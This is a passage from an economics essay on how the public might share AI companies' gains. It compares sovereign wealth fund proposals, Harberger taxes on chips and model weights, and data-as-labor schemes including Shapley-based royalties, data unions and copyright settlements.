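Two earlier plans shaped the discussion. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a voluntary promise by AI companies to give humanity at large a rising share of their profits once these passed a set fraction of world output. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would pay in 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land, and every adult citizen would receive a payment. The 2.5 percent rate happens to match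 the one Weyl and Zhang had found for the Harberger tax, though Altman's plan includes no duty to sell.

By 2026 the idea had reached Congress. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. A seven-member board, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Each year the fund could pay out 5 percent of the stock's average market value, and Sanders estimates that the first dividend would be about $1,000 a person.

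McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the fund at about $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each American, so the dividend would leave almost nothing for the housing, education and health care that the bill also promises. Because the fund could not sell its shares, it would depend on the companies' dividends, and Sanders concedes that many of the companies make no profit.

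AI companies have made their own proposals for sharing the wealth. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Altman floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving American sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. President Trump has also talked of making the public a partner. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making money.

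The plans are easier to compare by the share of future income each would take. The last column gives that share, again assuming steady income and 5 percent interest. For a company with growing income, the yearly taxes would take a larger share than the column shows.

| Plan | What it takes | Who is paid | Public share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harberger tax (2018) | 7% a year of the self-assessed price of all assets | Every resident, after replacing other taxes | 58% |
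| Windfall Clause (2020) | A rising share of extremely large AI profits | Humanity at large | None below the threshold |
| American Equity Fund (2021) | 2.5% a year of large companies' and land value | Every adult citizen | 33% |
| Sanders's bill (2026) | 50% of AI companies' stock, once | Every American, and public programmes | 50% |
| Altman's reported idea (2026) | 5% of leading AI companies' equity, once | US sovereign funds | 5% |

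Sanders would thus take nearly as much from AI companies as Posner and Weyl would from everyone. Altman's 5 percent equals a yearly tax of only about a quarter of one percent. The larger stake seems popular. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that 69 percent support making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund.

Other plans would tax the use of AI. A House bill described in Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) would put an excise tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, so the public would receive jobs and services rather than cheques. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) mentions a proposed excise tax on the energy that data centres use. In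 Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne argues for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

### What a self-assessed price would add

A self-assessed price could help with assets that rarely trade, such as land under Altman's plan, a private company, or the AI division of a larger firm. It would add little to a yearly tax on listed companies, whose shares already have a market price, and nothing to a plan that takes shares once, because the government can take half of a company's stock without knowing its value. Sanders's bill would make companies that also do other business separate their AI business from the rest, and they would have a reason to leave valuable assets on the untaxed side. A firm that had to sell its AI division at the price it declared would be less inclined to move assets out first, since it would risk selling what was left of the division at a low price.

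Computing power looks like the most promising case for a Harberger tax, which would discourage companies from hoarding chips. Unlike a token tax, it applies to ownership rather than use, so companies would owe as much on idle chips as on busy ones. A company with 10,000 chips that it priced at $30,000 each would owe $21 million a year at a 7 percent rate, and a university or a rival could buy the chips at that price.

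Posner and Weyl's rules for setting rates conflict when applied to AI hardware. They recommend a high rate for high-tech equipment, because the best user changes quickly as technology advances, but a low rate for goods with close substitutes. Chips of the same model are interchangeable, so a chip's owner has little monopoly power for the tax to remove. But a data centre's site, power supply and chips are worth more together, so its owner would list them as one item, at a price of billions that few could pay.

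Having few buyers creates two problems. First, Posner and Weyl admit that if only one company could plausibly buy an asset, it and the owner could agree on a low declared price and split the tax saved. They consider such deals unstable, because the buyer could break its word and take the asset at the low price. Second, a buyer may value an asset because buying it would harm competition. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to a small company that owns it and $15 billion to the market leader, which would shelve it and raise its own prices. Under the tax, this counts as an efficient sale, and the small company has to accept it. Officials would have to block the sale under antitrust law, and would again be deciding who may own what.

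### A duty to sell model weights

The duty to sell is least suited to model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. Companies therefore have to protect the weights of their strongest models from thieves and hostile governments, but the Harberger tax would oblige them to sell to any buyer at the listed price. Even an inspection would be risky. Posner and Weyl would let a buyer lock in the price and examine an asset for a fee of perhaps 1 percent, which would be $100 million for a $10 billion model. A government might pay that just to learn how the model works.

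Weights are also easy to copy, so the seller of a model, unlike the seller of a house, can keep a duplicate, and the buyer can't easily prove that it exists. If the law let both buyer and seller use the model, the sale would amount to a compulsory licence, and the price would have to reflect the new competition between them.

The government could limit sales to approved buyers, but it would then have to lower the tax rate to keep owners honest. In the earlier example, let q be the share of buyers who pass the security check. The owner now names a price of 0.8 − t/(2q), so the rate at which she names her true value falls from 40 percent to 40 percent of q. If one buyer in twenty passes, that rate is 2 percent. At the original 20 percent, she would name the lowest price she could, because the tax on a higher price would cost her more than she could expect to lose from a forced sale. If the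 law exempted weights from the duty to sell altogether, a company could declare them to be worth 1 cent.

Under Posner and Weyl's scheme for company takeovers, shareholders would post prices for their shares, and anyone could gain control of the company by paying those prices. This would partly solve the problem, because the model's weights could stay on the same guarded servers. But the new owner would decide who could use the model and whether to keep its safeguards, so the government would still have to screen buyers. A public fund that holds shares and never sells them, as in Sanders's bill, gives the public a claim on the income without forcing anyone to transfer the weights.

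## Data as labor and payment for AI training data

Data as labor would pay people for helping to make the product, whereas a fund like the one in Sanders's bill would pay them because they are Americans. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that online companies should pay users for what they contribute. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) made the economic case in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* Lanier and Weyl were two of the five authors, and Posner and Weyl wrote a chapter on the idea in their book.

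### Unpaid work for a few buyers

People produce training data when they tag a friend in a photograph, tell Alexa to skip a song or review a barbershop. These examples come from Brookings' *Should we treat data as labor?*, a shorter version of the argument for general readers. Companies treat such data as a by-product of consumption that they are free to collect. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that this causes two problems.

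The first is inequality. Facebook, Google and Microsoft were each worth about as much as Walmart or more, but employed between a tenth and a hundredth as many people. The authors roughly estimate that the share of these companies' income that went to workers was a small fraction of the usual 60 to 70 percent.

The second problem is poor data. Free services collect plenty of data about leisure but little about work, because workers expect pay and firms won't give away their internal records. AI companies therefore pay strangers on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label material they know little about, or persuade app users to give feedback for free. The authors think that paying the people who know the most would produce better data.

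Users do get free services in return, and Posner and Weyl count these as users' entire wage. They argue that this wage stays so low because a few companies buy most of the data and so have monopsony power, the buyer's equivalent of monopoly. How far a single buyer can hold down pay depends on the elasticity of supply, e, where 1 percent more pay brings e percent more work. If an hour of work is worth $10 to the company, its most profitable wage is 10e/(1 + e) dollars. That is $8 when e is 4, $5 when e is 1, and 91 cents when e is 0.1. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment on Mechanical Turk that randomly varied pay and found elasticities well below 1. Their own early results from a Microsoft programme that gave loyalty points for Bing searches showed even lower elasticities.

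These figures are better evidence of underpayment than of a large hidden supply of data. At an elasticity of 0.1, raising pay from 91 cents to $10 would bring only about 27 percent more work, so the case for higher pay depends on the quality of the data. Posner argues in *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor* that companies would get better data if they paid for specific contributions, as they already do when they hire people to label photos. He thinks they don't pay users because they benefit from a culture in which users don't expect to be paid.

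### What one more example is worth

Extra data soon adds almost nothing to a company's estimate of its customers' average age. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that it stays useful in machine learning because it lets a system take on tasks that were previously out of reach. In *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl give the example of speech recognition. Software that gets 90% of words right is nearly useless because correcting it takes so long, so the last few percentage points of accuracy may be worth more than the first 90.

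For data to keep its value, though, the gains from it have to grow as fast as the amount of data required. If the first 1,000 hours of recordings make a product worth $1 million, each hour is worth $1,000 on average. If the next improvement takes another 10,000 hours, it has to add $10 million for each of those hours to be worth as much. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues note that a few large firms dominate the data economy, as one would expect if returns to data fall slowly. But network effects or computing power could also explain that dominance, and the authors acknowledge that nobody had measured how much data contributes.

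Posner and Weyl's estimate of the money at stake rests mostly on assumptions. They suppose that AI whose makers do not pay for data will grow to 10 percent of the economy within twenty years, that fair pay would expand this sector by 30 percent, and that labour would receive two thirds of the sector's income, as it does elsewhere. The sector would then make up 13 percent of the economy, and two thirds of that is about 9 percent. For the United States in 2018, 9 percent of the economy was roughly $5,600 a person, or $22,000 for a household of four.

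Lanier gave a similar figure of about $20,000 for such a household in a 2019 newspaper article. Technology Liberation Front's *How do you value data?* (2019) worked this out to $10.95 per hour each member spends on social media, and called it high. The weakest assumption is the two-thirds share, which Posner and Weyl take from the rest of the economy instead of working out what data adds. Programmers' wages would also have to come out of that share.

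### Two ways to divide 80

Even if everyone agreed on what a model was worth, they would still have to decide how much of that value to credit to each person's data. Suppose a model is worth 60 if trained on either A's or B's data alone, and 80 if trained on both. Removing either person's data would then lower the model's value by 20. If the company pays each person this marginal contribution, A and B get 20 each and the company keeps 40 as data rent, the income it earns from data beyond what it paid.

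The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives each person the average of what she would add if people joined one at a time, taken over every possible order. Whichever of A and B joins first adds 60, and the other adds 20. Each therefore gets 40, and the company keeps nothing.

The difference between the rules depends on how much the two sets of data overlap.

| Overlap between A's and B's data | Value of both together | Marginal payment to each | Shapley payment to each | Most that A and B could demand jointly |
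|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Large | 80 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Complete | 60 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Most ordinary users are near the bottom of the table because millions of people write similar messages and click on similar things. If 100 people held the same data, each would have a marginal contribution of zero and a Shapley value of 0.6.

The Shapley value looks fairer, but it also rewards people for supplying duplicate data. Suppose that each person who supplies data loses the equivalent of 30 in effort or privacy. Both A and B take part for the Shapley payment of 40, although the second set of data adds only 20, which is less than the loss from supplying it. Under marginal payment, only one of them takes part, and she receives 60.

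In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with the Shapley value. They studied a platform that divides a fixed budget among contributors whose costs it doesn't know. If the platform pays in proportion to Shapley values, there may be no stable outcome, because for every group of participants somebody would do better by joining or leaving. If it pays in proportion to marginal contributions, a stable outcome always exists. When each person's cost is small compared with the budget, that outcome is worth at least about half of the best the platform could have bought if it had known everyone's costs. They also prove that no fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half.

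These results assume that each contribution is worth less as others join, but Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggest that returns to data might even increase. If A's and B's data were worth 10 each alone and 80 together, each would have a marginal contribution of 70. The company would owe 140 for a model worth 80, so it could not pay by this rule.

### Royalties for four painters

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, tested Shapley payment on real models. They took an image model trained on a large collection of paintings, excluding those by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and trained it further on different combinations of the four painters' work. They measured each combination's contribution to a picture by how likely the resulting model was to produce that picture. Each painter's royalty share is his Shapley value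 on this measure, divided by the total for all four.

The painter whose style the picture resembled received the largest share, and when a picture blended styles, each painter involved earned royalties. A test on text gave similar results. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts scored highest, full medical papers also scored well, and Wikipedia made a small contribution. Proceedings of the European Parliament, many of them in foreign languages, scored below zero, which the payment rule treats as zero.

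When a prompt had nothing to do with the four painters, their shares came out nearly equal. Wang and colleagues count this in the method's favour. But the shares must add up to 100 percent, so each painter would collect about a quarter of the royalties on a picture that his work had hardly influenced.

Computation is the larger obstacle, because the basic method requires training a separate model for each combination of owners. Four owners can form 16 combinations, and twenty can form more than a million. Researchers have developed approximations that need less computation, and a company could assess a small sample of its sales instead of every picture. Still, Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of owners, and warn that a very small source would get a minimal share that might be mostly noise. The method therefore suits a record label or a newspaper group much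 better than the users Posner and Weyl had in mind.

### What a union could withhold

A and B do better if they bargain together. Each can threaten the company with a loss of 20 alone, but together they can threaten it with the loss of all 80, however much their data overlaps. Posner and Weyl therefore want data unions that would bargain for their members, certify the quality of their data and help them develop their skills.

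A union of Facebook users could ask its members to stay off the site for a day, or route their access through the union's own platform so that it could enforce a strike electronically. Because users are also the audience for advertising, the company would lose revenue as well as data during a strike. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) extends the case to AI. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and the gains go to whoever can gather and process it. Collective bargaining could restore the incentive to produce it.

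A union needs very wide membership when its members' data is easy to replace. If 100 people hold the same data and 99 of them strike, the company can still get all of it from the one who doesn't, who could charge a good price. A union of radiologists or of people who speak a rare language would have more power with far fewer members. A strike also stops only new data. In 2018 Posner and Weyl were thinking of advertising businesses, which need fresh information every day. But a company that has trained a language model on old web pages keeps the model when the people who wrote those pages strike.

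### Objections to paying users

The payments would probably be small. A company that divided $10 billion a year equally among a billion users would pay each of them $10. Critics think this undermines the claim that data work could replace lost jobs.

Companies might also recover the payments by raising their prices. Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018) models a monopolist that charges for its service. If the service is worth $10 a month to a user after she allows for the loss of privacy, the monopolist charges $10. If it has to pay her $4 for her data, it charges $14. On a free service funded by advertising, the payment works more like a minimum wage. Users can gain from it, but the company may use less data, which is bad for those who like a personalised service. A company can't use a price rise to recover what it pays a novelist whose books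 trained a chatbot she never uses, because she isn't a customer.

Nintil (2018), a blog that collected criticism of the book, reports that the economist Arnold Kling also found fault with the data chapter. He worried that Posner and Weyl wanted to back their experiments with "state power instead of skin-in-the-game". That objection applies to the "minimum data wage" that Brookings readers were asked to consider, but hardly to a voluntary union or a start-up that pays for data at its own risk.

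Privacy is harder to fit into a labour market, because a person who sells her messages also sells what her friends wrote to her. Weyl later called the chapter's opening story ludicrous because in it an AI system induces one person to share information that is mostly about others. Two friends who each have a copy of the same conversation are in the last row of the table. Either can supply it, so neither can charge much, and the seller doesn't bear the other's loss of privacy. Weyl considers this perhaps the strongest argument for data unions. He adds that the book concentrated on pay and neglected other things a union could bargain over, such as privacy and the quality of information.

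A union could stop friends from undercutting each other, but its majority might still sell data that a minority wanted to keep private. The Institute for Family Studies' *Building a Family First Digital Economy* proposes a "right of digital association" that would give households and civic institutions, as well as individuals, rights over the data they produce together. Members of these groups could still disagree about whether to sell the data.

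### Who gets paid in 2026

The largest payment so far has gone to copyright holders. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 per book, and authors or publishers have claimed 91 percent of the more than 482,000 books it covers.

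The settlement shows what collective action can achieve. Three authors brought the case as a class action, so it covered everyone eligible who did not opt out, without the need to recruit members that a data union would face. But Anthropic was paying for piracy. An earlier judge in the case had ruled that training on copyrighted books was not illegal in itself. On his reasoning, a company that buys its copies lawfully owes the authors nothing more, however much its model earns. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI, but no payment for training on their scripts.

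American courts have not settled whether training counts as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counts 142 American copyright cases over generative AI, and Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. In the litigation against OpenAI, the US government filed a statement in early September 2026 supporting the view that training is fair use. The statement does not bind the judge, but if the courts agree with it, copyright holders will have less power to demand payment for training and will depend more on controlling access to their work.

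Parallel (2026), a company that sells web access to AI developers, says that 79 percent of major news sites already block at least one AI crawler, the software that collects their pages. Several kinds of paid access have also emerged. Fortune (2026) describes fixed-fee licences between OpenAI and publishers such as the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, and a Cloudflare product, launched as a private test in 2025, that lets a site charge crawlers a flat price per request.

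Parallel's scheme, Index, is closer to the theory. It estimates how much each source contributed to an AI agent's completed task and is meant to pay publishers accordingly. Fortune is a member. Parallel describes its measure as both the Shapley value and the "marginal contribution", although the two would pay A 40 and 20 respectively. The choice matters a great deal to a newspaper whose rivals report the same story. Index pays only for what agents read while doing a task, so people whose work was used to train the underlying model get nothing.

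Companies also hire people, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, to write examples and grade a model's answers, often through contractors. This fits the prediction that harder tasks would make good human data worth paying for. But these workers earn a fee for their time and usually have no claim on the model's later revenue, so companies can keep the data rent.

Ordinary users, the people the book was about, mostly still receive free services instead of money. Bing's loyalty points were a small exception. Licensing can widen the gap between users and whoever controls the archive of their data, because the controller receives the fee. In 2024 Reddit signed deals that gave Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts, and the fees went to Reddit. A "data dividend" for the public has been discussed in American politics since at least 2019, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked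 his staff to design one.

### Synthetic data

AI companies can also train models on synthetic data, which is text and examples that other models have produced. This gives them an alternative to human suppliers, which limits what a union can demand. Suppose synthetic data alone would make the model in the earlier example worth 50. If A and B strike together, the company now loses 30 instead of 80.

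The threat is greatest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers and keep the good ones. It is smaller where the data records information that no model could supply, such as what happened at yesterday's council meeting, how a patient responded to a drug, or what people in a particular town find funny. People who provide such new information will keep some bargaining power, but those who provide more examples of ordinary prose will lose most of theirs.

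Synthetic data also makes the form of payment more important. A model can produce useful examples only because it first learned from people's work, but someone who sold her work for a fixed fee gets nothing when those examples train the next model. A royalty could cover that later use if the contract includes it and somebody can trace her contribution through both models.
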